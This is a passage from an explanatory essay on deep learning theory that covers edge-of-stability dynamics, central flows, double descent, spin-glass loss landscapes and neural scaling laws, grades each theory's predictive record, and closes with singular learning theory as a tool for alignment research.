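In all the other directions, the weights keep moving downhill. Gradient descent therefore roughly follows the path of an algorithm that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. This explains why a large learning rate can speed up training despite the swings.

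The analysis covers only one direction at the threshold. In practice, several directions usually reach it one after another, and their oscillations interact chaotically. Damian and colleagues also needed a more elaborate version of the equations for some experiments, especially those with logistic loss.

### Averaging out the swings

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, found a way around the chaos. They stopped tracking individual swings and calculated the average path of the weights. The average of x is zero, because the weights spend as much time on one side as on the other, so the term xSu drops out. The average of x² is not zero. If we call it σ², the average path follows

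dw/dt = −η [∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

This equation is a central flow. To find σ², Cohen and colleagues used the fact that the sharpness stays at 2/η. Only one value makes the downward push from the swings exactly cancel the upward push from ordinary descent:

σ² = 2α/β

In the example above, σ² is 1 and the swings add 10 to the loss on average. When several directions are at the threshold, σ² becomes a matrix that describes the swings in all of them at once, and a computer has to solve a small optimization problem to find it at each moment.

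In the flow, a larger learning rate makes the weights move faster and, separately, confines them to a flatter region by lowering the sharpness limit 2/η.

The derivation takes the sharpness of 2/η from experiments, so by Worrall's standard that value is no evidence for central flows. The size of the swings and the path of the weights are better tests, because nobody used them to set anything in the equation, which has no fitted constants.

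Cohen and colleagues ran these tests on six architectures, including a transformer and Mamba, a newer design for processing sequences. They trained the networks on small sets of photographs and an artificial sorting task. In a vision transformer, which classifies images, one direction reached the threshold at about step 2,900 and another at about step 3,600. The weights stayed close to the central flow throughout, but drifted far from the path that gradient descent would take with infinitely small steps. The flow also correctly predicted the smoothed loss curve and the variance of the swings in each direction, even though the individual swings looked erratic.

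It is less accurate when the learning rate is very large, when a spike in the loss is extreme, or when the network uses ReLU units, whose slope changes abruptly. It is also often less accurate with cross-entropy than with squared error, which matters for language models because they train with cross-entropy.

The flow also takes a lot of computation because it needs third derivatives of the loss, so all of the tests used small networks. Even where the flow is accurate, using it to forecast a training run requires the network and its training data, and takes much more computation than training the network.

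### The first overshoot

In a central flow, the sharpness rises to 2/η and stops. In real training it overshoots and oscillates for a while before settling. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, reproduced this with three linked equations, for the centre of the swing, its direction and its size. The equation for the size x is

dx/dt = (S − 2/η) x

A central flow sets the swing to its balancing size immediately. In Edge Flow, the swing starts tiny, and the sharpness keeps rising while the swing grows. In a convolutional network trained on 1,000 photographs, both flows tracked the weights and the loss over the long run, but only Edge Flow showed the overshoot in sharpness. Its oscillations differed somewhat from those of gradient descent, which Marion attributes to small errors in the numerical solution.

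Edge Flow is also cheaper. In its coarsest form, one step costs about three times as much as a step of gradient descent.

Marion used the model to look for ways to prevent the loss spike at the start of the edge of stability. In a small network trained on 400 photographs, calculating the motion of the centre in finer steps removed the spike. Starting from a wider swing made both the overshoot and the spike smaller. Marion suggests that adding a little noise along the direction of greatest curvature might stabilize large training runs, but did not test this.

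Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, explain why a central flow has no overshoot. The weights jump from side to side at every step, the sharpness rises and falls over a longer cycle, and the centre of the oscillation drifts more slowly still. A central flow averages over the whole sharpness cycle, which removes the overshoot. Their own model, rod flow, treats two successive positions of the weights as the ends of a moving rod and averages only over the side-to-side jumps. Marion had pointed out that the original rod flow did not capture self-stabilization when the sharpness first reaches the threshold. The 2026 paper corrects an error in the original, and the new version follows training through this stage.

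### Momentum, Adam and small batches

Other optimizers have different thresholds. For gradient descent with the usual form of momentum m, the quadratic calculation gives (2 + 2m)/η. With m = 0.9 and η = 0.01, that is 380 instead of 200. For Nesterov momentum, the threshold is this divided by 1 + 2m, or about 136. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, the sharpness rose to the threshold for each method and levelled off there. These results are stronger evidence than the match at 2/η alone, because the quadratic calculation gives a different threshold for each method.

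Cohen and several others reported in 2022 that Adam also trains at an edge of stability. Adam effectively uses a different learning rate for each weight, so the relevant sharpness is that of the loss after each weight is rescaled accordingly. Adam also averages past gradients where ordinary momentum adds them up, which is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 − m. The threshold for the rescaled sharpness is therefore (2 + 2m)/((1 − m)η), or 38/η at the common setting m = 0.9.

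Cohen and colleagues derived a central flow for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum. When the weights swing, the gradients get larger, and since RMSProp divides by their typical size, its steps get smaller. RMSProp therefore adapts to the curvature without measuring it. When the learning rate is already large, doubling it mostly widens the swings and leaves the actual step sizes almost unchanged.

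The swings also move RMSProp towards flatter regions, where it can take larger steps. When Cohen and colleagues removed this effect from the flow, the weights moved into sharper regions and the loss fell more slowly. Most earlier theory treated curvature as something fixed that an optimizer has to adapt to.

Regis and Chewi have since derived central flows for momentum, Adam and AdamW. In their tests, which again used full batches, the flows tracked these optimizers too.

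Training with small batches is harder to describe. As with catapults on single examples, small batches can make training unstable at a learning rate η that is stable for full batches, so the full-batch curvature has to stay below 2/η.

In experiments too, the full-batch sharpness stays below 2/η under stochastic gradient descent, and smaller batches make it lower. In 2024 Arseniy Andreyev and Pierfrancesco Beneventano reported that the curvature of each small batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches, settles at 2/η instead. They called this regime the edge of stochastic stability.

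Models that treat gradient noise as a temperature do not replace this account, because with full batches the noise disappears and they reduce to gradient descent with infinitely small steps. That limit does not describe training at the edge of stability. It is also unclear whether stochastic gradient descent has a central flow, since its random steps may not oscillate around a single path.

### Why does the sharpness rise?

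Nobody has a general explanation of progressive sharpening. Damian and colleagues assume that ordinary descent raises the sharpness (α > 0). Central flows and Edge Flow include the effect only because they use the real network's loss.

Theorists have shown progressive sharpening in simplified cases. Atish Agarwala and others found it in models that are quadratic in their weights, and another group proved it for a two-layer network. In experiments, deeper networks and harder tasks produce more sharpening. But no theory can predict from an architecture and a dataset how sharp the loss will become, so an engineer has to train the network to find out when it will reach the edge of stability.

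It is also unclear how training at the edge of stability affects the finished model. A central flow describes the loss as a function of the weights, without reference to the network that produced it. We can use it to show that a larger learning rate imposes a stricter limit on the sharpness, but not to find what the network learns differently as a result. In one experiment by Damian and colleagues, larger learning rates gave better accuracy on new data. The 2021 paper did not claim that sharpness and accuracy are connected.

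### Two grades

Experimenters discovered the edge of stability. Linear theory had wrongly predicted that the sharpness of an ordinary network would stay at its initial value. Jastrzębski's conjecture was right, but it came from measurements rather than theory.

Self-stabilization and central flows rate as *explained afterwards, then predicted something new*. Both started from a known fact and then derived the size of the swings, the path of the weights and the smoothed loss. As with the catapult, the derivations and their tests appeared together. Marion's comparison, using a central flow on a separate convolutional network, provides useful independent support. Neither theory relies on infinite width or on averages over random weights, so their success adds little to the record of the two older traditions.

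No widely used training method appears to have come from this work. Damian and colleagues use self-stabilization to explain why warmup works, but engineers were already using warmup. Cohen and colleagues describe central flows as a tool for understanding optimizers, not a practical way to train, though they hope the flows will help people design optimizers.

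## Did statistical mechanics foresee double descent and the shape of loss landscapes?

The statistical mechanics of learning had an earlier success with double descent, in which test error peaks where the model can just fit its training data. Physicists calculated this peak for simple models around 1990, but most machine learning researchers first heard of it in 2018 or 2019.

### The peak in the physics literature

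In *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent*, Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) trace the peak to a 1989 paper by F. Vallet and two co-workers, who trained linear classifiers on artificial data. They used minimum-norm least squares, which picks the weights with the smallest squared error and breaks ties by choosing the weights with the smallest sum of squares. As they added training data, the test error rose to a peak and then fell.

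A year later Manfred Opper and three colleagues derived the peak mathematically. They used the same limit as the perceptron calculation, with α examples per weight. In the settings they studied, the error peaks at α = 1 and falls on either side. Yann LeCun and others analyzed the same effect in linear regression in 1991, and *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (2021) also lists work by Krogh and Hertz from 1992 among the first theoretical explanations.

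The physicists also calculated a case without a peak. The perceptron of optimal stability places its dividing plane as far as possible from the nearest training examples, and its error falls steadily as data accumulate. Support vector machines, a popular type of classifier, work in much the same way. In 2000 Robert Duin found on real data that a least-squares classifier had a peak and a linear support vector machine did not.

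### Why the error peaks

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give an exact formula. Suppose the desired output is a weighted sum of p random Gaussian features plus noise with variance σ², and the squares of the true weights add up to r². A linear model that uses all p features learns from n training examples by minimum-norm least squares. Its expected squared error on a new example is

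E = σ² (1 + p/(n − p − 1)) if p ≤ n − 2

E = r² (1 − n/p) + σ² (1 + n/(p − n − 1)) if p ≥ n + 2

and it is infinite in between. Leo Breiman and David Freedman had worked out the first line in 1983.

With 100 examples and σ² = r² = 1, the formula gives these errors:

| Features p | Noise in the new example | Error from fitting noise | Error from missed signal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1.02 | 0 | 2.02 |
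| 90 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| 98 | 1 | 98 | 0 | 99 |
| 102 | 1 | 100 | 0.02 | 101.02 |
| 200 | 1 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 2.01 |

Nearly all of the peak comes from fitting noise. In the smallest case, with one feature x and one training example, the model estimates the weight as y/x, so its error is the noise divided by x. The error is very large when x is close to zero, and the mean squared error is infinite for Gaussian x because the average of 1/x² is infinite.

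With p features and still only one example, minimum-norm least squares divides by x₁² + … + xₚ² instead. That sum is tiny only if every feature is tiny. Its inverse averages 1/(p − 2), which is 1 for three features and 1/8 for ten. Similarly, when p is close to n in a larger problem, some combination of features hardly varies across the training examples, and the model needs huge weights on it to fit the noise. Extra features let the model fit the same noise with smaller weights. But n examples can determine only n of the p directions in weight space, so the model misses more of the signal as p grows.

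The formula also implies that more data can increase the error. A model with 98 features has an error of 2.55 with 50 examples, 99 with 100 examples and 1.97 with 200.

The second descent doesn't always lead to a better model. In the table, the models with 200 and 1,000 features don't quite match a model that always answers zero, which has an error of 2. Large models do best when the signal is strong and spread over many features. In one of Belkin, Hsu and Xu's examples, there are 100 features, 40 training examples and a noise variance of 1/25, and always answering zero gives an error of 1.04. If we add features in random order, no model with up to 40 features beats that error, but the model with all 100 reaches 0.67. If we could instead add the most important features first, the best model would have fewer features than examples.

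In *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) studied a case closer to neural networks, in which each feature is a noisy measurement of a few hidden variables. Adding features then gives a more precise estimate of those variables, and the error can keep falling however large the model gets. They note that the link to neural networks holds only in the lazy regime, and that networks that learn their features may behave differently.

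### The peak in neural networks

The name "double descent" comes from Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. They first trained only the last layer of two-layer networks on 10,000 handwritten digits. With 10,000 random features, the classifier was useless. With many more features, it beat every smaller model, and the kernel method that corresponds to infinitely many features did best.

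They also trained both layers of a network on 4,000 digits in ten categories. The network produces ten outputs for each digit, so we would expect it to need about 40,000 weights to fit the data. The peak appeared near that number, at about 50 hidden units. Random forests, which average many decision trees, showed a similar curve.

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) extended the result to residual networks, convolutional networks and transformers. The peak was strongest when they deliberately mislabeled some training images. With correct labels, residual networks had only a plateau on CIFAR-10 but still had a peak on CIFAR-100, which has more categories. For some sizes of transformer, training on 4.5 times as many sentences made translation worse. Test error could also fall, rise and fall again during a single training run.

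Counting weights was no longer enough to locate the peak. Wrong labels and data augmentation both moved it towards larger models, because they make the training set harder to fit. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore defined a training procedure's effective model complexity as the largest number of examples it can fit almost perfectly. They found the peak where this number is close to the size of the training set. But engineers have to train networks to measure effective model complexity, so they can't use it to forecast the peak from the architecture and data alone. Nakkiran and colleagues also left open how far from the peak a model must be for extra size to help reliably.

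Some later work questions whether the second descent contradicts the textbook claim that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model becomes more complex. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measures how complex a network's predictions are on unseen CIFAR-10 images and finds that bigger networks do not necessarily learn more complex functions. If so, the U-shaped curve can still hold, but parameter count is a poor measure of complexity.

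### Why did the early result change nothing?

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues suggested that the peak had escaped notice because it is narrow, statisticians usually worked with a small fixed set of features, and common training practices hide it. Loog and colleagues replied in a letter to the journal that the peak had not been overlooked, and cited the physics papers. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) likewise argues that double descent is hardly a modern deep learning phenomenon. The physicists had published in journals such as *Europhysics Letters* and often plotted error against examples per weight, so an engineer choosing a model size could easily have missed the connection.

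But engineers who had read those papers would have had little reason to act on the peak, because a penalty on large weights removes it. *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that, in the same linear problem, more data never increases the expected error if the penalty is the best one. The best penalty strength is pσ²/r², which changes the errors in the table above to roughly 1.4 for 50 features, 1.6 for 98 and 1.8 for 200. The proof assumes independent features with equal variance, and the paper gives a counterexample with a different kind of data. In its experiments, tuned penalties had the same effect on convolutional networks. Vallet's group had already shown in 1989 that some form of regularization helps.

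Early stopping, which ends training when the error on held-out data stops improving, usually has the same effect because the network never fits its training data completely. Nakkiran and Kaplun's group found one exception, in residual networks trained on CIFAR-100 with correct labels. Many image classifiers were also too small to reach the peak. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues estimated that fitting all of ImageNet takes about a billion weights, because it has about a million images and a thousand categories. Jeffares and van der Schaar add that double descent generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models.

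The second descent could have mattered more than the peak, because it means that a model with far more weights than examples can still do well on new data. A standard statistics textbook warned that a model with no training error will typically generalize poorly. But by the time the 1990 result resurfaced, engineers had already learned from experiments that such large models can generalize well.

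The grade is *predicted in advance*, because the derivation came more than 25 years before anyone measured the peak in deep networks. Opper's group studied linear models, so their calculation predicts and explains the peak but doesn't give its position or height in a deep network. For linear classifiers, Vallet's simulations came before the derivation.

### Spin glasses and bad minima

Theorists have also used statistical mechanics to explain why gradient descent works. A neural network's loss could have many local minima, where every small change to the weights raises the loss even though much better settings exist elsewhere. Gradient descent could get stuck in one of them.

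A simple count suggests that this is unlikely in a large network. Where the gradient is zero, the loss curves up or down along each direction in weight space, and a local minimum must curve up along all of them. If each direction independently had an even chance of curving up, the chance of a minimum would be 1 in 1,024 with 10 weights and about 1 in 10³⁰ with 100. The other points are saddles, which have at least one way down. The directions are not actually independent, and the odds depend on the loss. In the random functions that physicists study, points with a high loss are almost all saddles, and the minima lie close to the lowest value.

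Pascanu, Ganguli and colleagues (2014) applied this argument to neural networks in *On the saddle point problem for non-convex optimization*. They claimed that saddles are the main obstacle to training, rather than local minima, because the flat regions around saddles slow training and look like minima. This paper relied on theory, with only preliminary tests of a new optimizer, the saddle-free Newton method, which is designed to escape saddles quickly. A month later, *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) added empirical evidence for the argument itself.

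Anna Choromanska and colleagues proposed a more specific model in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* (2014). They compared the loss to the energy of a spin glass, a magnet in which some pairs of atoms, chosen at random, tend to align and others tend to point in opposite directions. No arrangement of the atoms can match all of these tendencies at once, so the energy has a huge number of valleys.

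The comparison starts from the paths through a ReLU network, each running from one input through one unit per layer to the output. A path whose units are all active contributes its input multiplied by the weights along it, so with H layers of weights, the output is a sum of products of H weights. The energy of a spherical spin glass is also a sum of products of H variables, but each product has its own random coefficient.

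Mathematicians had already worked out the landscape of this spin glass. Near the lowest energy there are only minima. Somewhat higher up there are also saddles with one downhill direction, then saddles with two, and so on. With many variables, the minima lie in a narrow band just above the lowest one. If a large network's loss has the same structure, it hardly matters which minimum gradient descent finds.

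To turn the network into a spin glass, Choromanska and colleagues had to make several assumptions:

- Whether a path is active is random and doesn't depend on the input. In a real ReLU network, the input and the weights determine it.
- Every path has its own independent Gaussian input. A network with 784 input pixels, two hidden layers of 100 units and one output has 7.84 million paths, which share the same 784 pixels and 88,500 weights.
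- The squares of the weights add up to a fixed number, whereas training normally changes that sum.
- The task has two classes and uses one of two particular loss functions, neither of which is cross-entropy.

In *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions*, Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2020) call these assumptions very strong. They remove the restriction to ReLU units and conclude that the spin-glass model has strengths and weaknesses. *The Loss Surface of Residual Networks* (2016) extends the comparison to networks with skip connections.

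The most serious problem is that the spin glass replaces the data with random numbers, which have none of the structure that a network can learn from real images and labels. Its energy formula also leaves out the number of training examples, and later experiments suggest that this number matters a great deal.

In 2018 and 2019 Stefano Spigler, Mario Geiger and others compared training to jamming, the sudden change that makes loose grains rigid when packed tightly enough. In this comparison, each training example is a constraint, and each weight gives the network some freedom to satisfy it. The researchers trained deep fully connected networks on handwritten digits and found that training reached almost zero loss once the number of weights passed a threshold. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues also report that training below the threshold depends heavily on the random starting weights, while larger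 models are easy to train.

These results support the claim that large networks rarely get stuck, but suggest a different reason. A network is large enough to avoid getting stuck when it has enough weights for its dataset, a condition the spin-glass model can't represent. The error peak of double descent appears at the same threshold, so the jamming comparison links double descent to whether training gets stuck.

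The spin-glass theory of the loss landscape rates as *explained afterwards only*, because by 2014 engineers were already training large networks from random starting weights without getting stuck in bad minima. The claim that minima and saddles are arranged in layers was new for networks, but the evidence for it comes from spin glasses and small networks. The saddle-free Newton method hasn't replaced the optimizers that engineers use for large models, such as AdamW and Muon.

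## Can the theory predict scaling laws?

A language model's loss falls smoothly as a power of model size, data or compute, and rarely shows a double-descent peak. Engineers found these scaling laws by measurement and use them to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. If a theory could predict the laws, a developer could forecast how much a larger run would lower the loss without first paying for a series of smaller runs.

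### What engineers measured

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) traces power laws in the amount of data back to 1993. The first broad survey, *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), came from the Chinese company Baidu. It used about 50 years of GPU time to train translation, language, image and speech models on increasingly large parts of each dataset. The error fell roughly as m^(−β) for m training examples, with β usually between 0.07 and 0.35. Better architectures and optimizers lowered the error but didn't seem to change β.

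Theorists had expected steeper curves. In the early 1990s, Shun-ichi Amari and others used statistical mechanics to calculate β = 0.5, 1 or 2, depending on their assumptions. For translation, Hestness and colleagues first tried to match the theory's assumptions by keeping the model's size fixed and allowing for an error floor. They found β = 0.30 and 0.36 for two model sizes, both below 0.5. When they instead picked the best model for each amount of data, as engineers would, β was only 0.128. At that rate, halving the error takes about 225 times as much data, compared with 4 times at β = 0.5.

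Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted similar laws to transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for training tokens and 0.050 for compute, so halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute.

Developers could also use these fits to divide a compute budget between the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D. For 100 times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues' fits recommend about 29 times the parameters and only 3.5 times the tokens. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and others at DeepMind trained the Chinchilla models and concluded that N and D should grow in proportion, so both should rise tenfold. This advice shaped later training recipes, and it came from further measurements rather than theory.

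Hoffmann's group used a formula that is now standard:

L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

Here L₀ is a floor that exists because text is partly unpredictable. The group estimated β at 0.28, and *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) cites a replication that found 0.37. Kaplan and colleagues got 0.095 using formulas with no floor, which may explain much of the difference. For example, if the loss is 2 + D^(−1/3), it falls from 3 at D = 1 to 2.1 at D = 1,000, and a power law with no floor through those two points has an exponent of only 0.05. To compare a theory's exponent with a measurement, we need to know whether each refers to the whole loss or to the part above the floor.

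### A power law from kernel regression

Kernel regression gives a simple derivation of a scaling law. It learns pattern i with learnability λᵢ/(λᵢ + κ), and the learnabilities add up to the number of examples m. Suppose the eigenvalues λᵢ and the amounts vᵢ of each pattern in the target both follow power laws:

λᵢ = i^(−a) and vᵢ² = i^(−b), with a and b greater than 1

The learnability is close to 1 when λᵢ is well above κ and close to 0 when it is well below. The kernel therefore learns roughly the first m patterns, which puts κ near m^(−a). The patterns it misses contribute an error of about

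m^(−(b−1)) / (b − 1)

so the exponent is b − 1. The patterns it has partly learned add an error that shrinks at the same rate, provided that b is less than 2a + 1. For larger b they dominate, and the exponent is 2a. The factor E₀ in the full formula approaches the constant a, so it raises the curve without changing its slope.

If b = 1.3, the exponent is 0.3. The missed patterns contribute about 0.42 with 1,000 examples and 0.21 with 10,000, so ten times the data halves the error.

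Mathematicians had derived learning curves of this kind for kernels by 2007, a decade before the Baidu survey. But b describes how the target is spread across the patterns of one fixed kernel, and a real network's kernel changes during training. In Vyas and colleagues' experiments, the network's error fell faster with extra data than the kernel's did. Some solvable models include feature learning. *Coupled Scaling* (2026) lists a 2025 study of controlled tasks in which feature learning changed the exponents for training time and compute when the target was hard to learn. The study did not settle how the exponents for model size and data change.

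### Skills and dimensions

In 2023 Eric Michaud and others proposed that a language model learns a long list of separate skills, starting with the most common. Suppose skill k accounts for a share of the loss proportional to k^(−p) and appears in the text with a frequency proportional to k^(−q). In D tokens, skill k appears about D·k^(−q) times, so the model learns skills up to about k = D^(1/q). The loss from the remaining skills then falls as

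D^(−(p−1)/q)

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (Zhao and Ren, 2026) and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) both derive an exponent of this form. The exponent is 0.09 when p and q are both 1.1, close to Kaplan and colleagues' 0.095, and 0.33 when both are 1.5, close to the later measurements. The formula can match either result because there is no agreed way to list and count a model's skills. Theorists have proved versions of the skills account, but only for simplified models.

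*Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) calculates the loss of a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone and represents tokens by fixed random vectors. The loss depends on the model's width, the vocabulary size and how quickly token frequencies fall from common to rare. The calculated curves closely matched experiments on two collections of English text. This is a quantitative success, but the model is much simpler than a transformer, which uses far more than the previous token and learns its own representations.

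Another explanation starts from the dimension of the data, d, which is the number of independent ways the data vary. Photographs have thousands of pixels, but their d may be far smaller. If N parameters divide the d-dimensional space into N cells, each cell has a width of about N^(−1/d). A linear fit to a smooth function inside a cell has an error of roughly the width squared, so the squared error falls as N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.076 would require d to be about 53. *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021) is part of this line of work, which came after Kaplan and colleagues' measurements. It is unclear what d should be for text, and choosing d to match the measured exponent only fits a constant.

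### Are the exponents the same for all language models?

Liu and Gore argue that the data hardly affect the exponents of current language models. For a model with width n and ℓ layers, they propose

L = L₀ + A/D^(1/3) + B/n + C/ℓ

in which only the constants A, B, C and L₀ depend on the details. The width term comes from superposition, the storage of more features than a layer has dimensions. The features then have to overlap. Two random directions in n dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/n, so the interference shrinks at that rate. For depth, Liu and Gore argue that the layers make similar small corrections, and that averaging their errors gives 1/ℓ.

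The data term comes from softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. The scores have to keep growing to make the right token nearly certain, and the gradients shrink as the scores grow. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) reports that in toy models the loss falls as t^(−1/3) over training time t, while the scores grow as t^(1/3). These exponents follow if the loss is c/z for scores of size z, because gradient descent then raises z at a rate of c/z², so z³ grows in proportion to t. Language models mostly see each piece of text once, so training time is roughly proportional to D.

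The formula also predicts how the loss changes with model size. A transformer has N ≈ 12n²ℓ parameters, so if width and depth grow in proportion, each grows as N^(1/3) and the last two terms fall as N^(−1/3). If N and D also grow in proportion, as Hoffmann's group advised, the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −1/6.

Liu and Gore fitted the formula to three families of models. On four models from the public Pythia family, they also let the time exponent vary and got values from 0.31 to 0.37. But Hoffmann's 0.28 and the replication's 0.37 were already known. Liu and Gore also left out runs with too little data, which did not follow the formula. They acknowledge that the hypothesis needs more verification.

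Other 2026 results are mixed. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling* (2026) reports that seven optimizers produced different training curves but the same exponent of 1/3 after tuning. *Coupled Scaling* lists studies in which exponents changed with the architecture or the optimizer, including one on networks that calculate forces between atoms. *ArchSpace* (2026) finds that a formula in which model size and data interact fits measured losses better than one that adds a separate term for each. Liu and Gore expect such interactions to matter less in large, well-trained models.

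### Predicting the exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculated different exponents for different texts. They began with how far back a model can usefully look. Tokens that are n positions apart are correlated, and the strength of the correlation falls roughly as n^(−β). In a dataset of P tokens, random sampling noise of about 1/√P hides any weaker correlation. Setting n^(−β) equal to P^(−1/2) gives the longest useful context:

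n\* = P^(1/(2β))

A longer context makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining uncertainty above the floor falls as n^(−γ). If the model quickly learns to use all the context within reach, the loss above the floor falls as

P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a set of short stories written by language models, Cagnetta and colleagues measured β = 0.88 and γ = 0.325, which gives an exponent of 0.185. Ten times the data should make the useful context 3.7 times longer and cut the loss above the floor by about a third. For Wikipedia articles, they measured β = 0.94 and γ = 0.265, which gives an exponent of 0.141. The team then trained small transformers on parts of both datasets. The measured exponents agreed with the calculated ones within the margins of error for all eight points on the Wikipedia curve and up to ten of the first twelve on the TinyStories curve. The losses for different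 context lengths also fell onto a single curve when rescaled with the same β and γ.

The prediction still requires training some models, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ by measuring how trained models' loss falls with context length. Several architectures gave about the same γ, including two that are not transformers, so it seems to be a property of the text. The useful context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens. The largest models train on trillions of tokens and can use contexts of more than 100,000, and nobody knows whether the formula holds at that scale.

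Liu and Gore reply that exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 describe early training, and that the curve later steepens to about 1/3. Part of the gap may also arise because Cagnetta and colleagues rescaled the loss without subtracting a floor.

### What would count as a prediction?

In April 2026 Simon and colleagues concluded that no framework could robustly predict the exponents in advance across realistic settings, though they cited Cagnetta and colleagues' work as progress. They also wrote that the observed exponents don't look like simple fractions, a claim Liu and Gore disputed two months later. Their first conclusion still holds, since theorists disagree about whether the exponents depend on the data.

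Simon and colleagues call predicting exponents a decisive test for any theory of scaling laws. An exponent is a single number that reflects the combined effect of the data, the architecture and the optimizer, and small errors in it grow with extrapolation. After a 1,000-fold increase in data, 38% of the initial loss above the floor remains if the exponent is 0.141, 28% if it is 0.185 and 10% if it is 1/3.

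To run the test, theorists could choose a type of text that nobody has used in a scaling study and measure its statistics. They would publish their predicted exponent, its margin of error, the range of dataset sizes and the method for estimating the loss floor before anyone trains the models. For Cagnetta and colleagues' formula, they would also have to estimate γ without using the models under test. A 2016 study estimated it at 0.23 by compressing text, mostly news articles.

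At least two other groups would then need to train the models, because fitted exponents can vary between teams that follow the same instructions. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) measured this variation for simpler methods, using 1,648 learning curves from 127 independent replicators.

The groups could also shuffle the sentences within each document and train again. Shuffling should change how correlations and predictability fall with distance, which should in turn change the exponent Cagnetta and colleagues predict, while the one Liu and Gore predict should stay at 1/3. The datasets would have to be large enough for the models to use contexts longer than a sentence.

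A theory would also need to do better than curve fitting. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports a fitted formula that extrapolates considerably more accurately than earlier ones when several settings change together. Engineers need the constants as well as the exponents. In Liu and Gore's account, the best number of tokens per parameter is the cube of a ratio of two constants, so overestimating the ratio by 26% doubles the result. They have no theory for calculating these constants from the data and the architecture.

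### Grading the scaling laws

Engineers discovered the scaling laws and used them to set compute budgets before theorists could explain them. The exponents from 1990s statistical mechanics *predicted wrongly* how error falls in deep networks, and so did the fixed kernels in Vyas and colleagues' experiments. For large language models, the accounts based on data dimension, discrete skills and a universal exponent of 1/3 are rated *explained afterwards only*.

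Cagnetta and colleagues' formula rates as *explained afterwards, then predicted something new*, for small transformers and two text datasets. They published the derivation and the tests together, so the grade would be more secure if another group confirmed the formula on new text. The formula draws on statistical physics, but it does not use the infinite-width limit or averaging over a network's weights.

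## Which parts of the theory do alignment researchers use as tools?

Alignment researchers mainly use the theory to study how structure forms inside a network and to trace the network's behaviour back to its training data. A few also want to calculate how often a network will do something rare and harmful. These uses draw on parts of the theory other than loss prediction, because even an accurate forecast of a language model's loss would not show what the model has learned or how it might fail.

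### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed for over two decades, comes from the statistical-mechanics side. It keeps the network's size fixed and lets the amount of data grow, whereas the kernel limit does the opposite. It replaces gradient descent with Bayesian inference. After n examples, each setting w of the weights has probability proportional to a prior times e^(−nL(w)), where L is the average loss. The exponential is the formula for the relative probability of finding a particle at w in an energy landscape L at temperature 1/n.

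The theory's central quantity, the learning coefficient λ, measures how tightly the data constrain the weights. Near a minimum, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest value shrinks roughly as ε^λ. For example, if a model has two weights, u and v, and its loss is u² + v², the low-loss region is a disc with area πε, so λ = 1. If the loss is (u + v)², raising u and lowering v by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged. The region is then a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½.

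In general, a direction in which the loss rises with the square of the distance adds ½ to λ, a direction in which it rises with the fourth power adds ¼, and a direction that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing. An ordinary statistical model with d parameters has λ = d/2. Neural networks have many directions with little or no effect on the loss, so their λ can be far smaller than d/2. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is the value of λ around one particular solution.

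Watanabe's free-energy formula gives the consequence for learning:

F = nL(w\*) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + smaller terms

Here e^(−F) is proportional to the total probability of the region around a solution w\*, so a lower F means a more probable solution. The whole number m usually matters little. Suppose solution A has λ = 10, and solution B has λ = 30 but a loss that is lower by 0.01. Compared with A, B's lower loss reduces F by 0.01n and its higher λ raises F by 20 ln n. With 10,000 examples, these amounts are 100 and 184, so nearly all the probability lies near A. They are equal at about 19,800 examples, and with 40,000 the probability has moved to B. Bayesian learning can thus jump from a simple solution to a more complex one as the number of examples grows.

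### Stages of training

Edmund Lau and colleagues devised a way to estimate the LLC of a trained network. Their method starts from the trained weights and takes many small, noisy steps of gradient descent, while a spring-like force pulls the weights back towards the start. It then averages how far the loss rises above its starting value and multiplies by nβ, where β controls the noise. If the loss along some direction is ½hu², where h is the curvature, the noise spreads u with variance 1/(nβh), so the average rise is 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives ½ for any h, as the definition requires.

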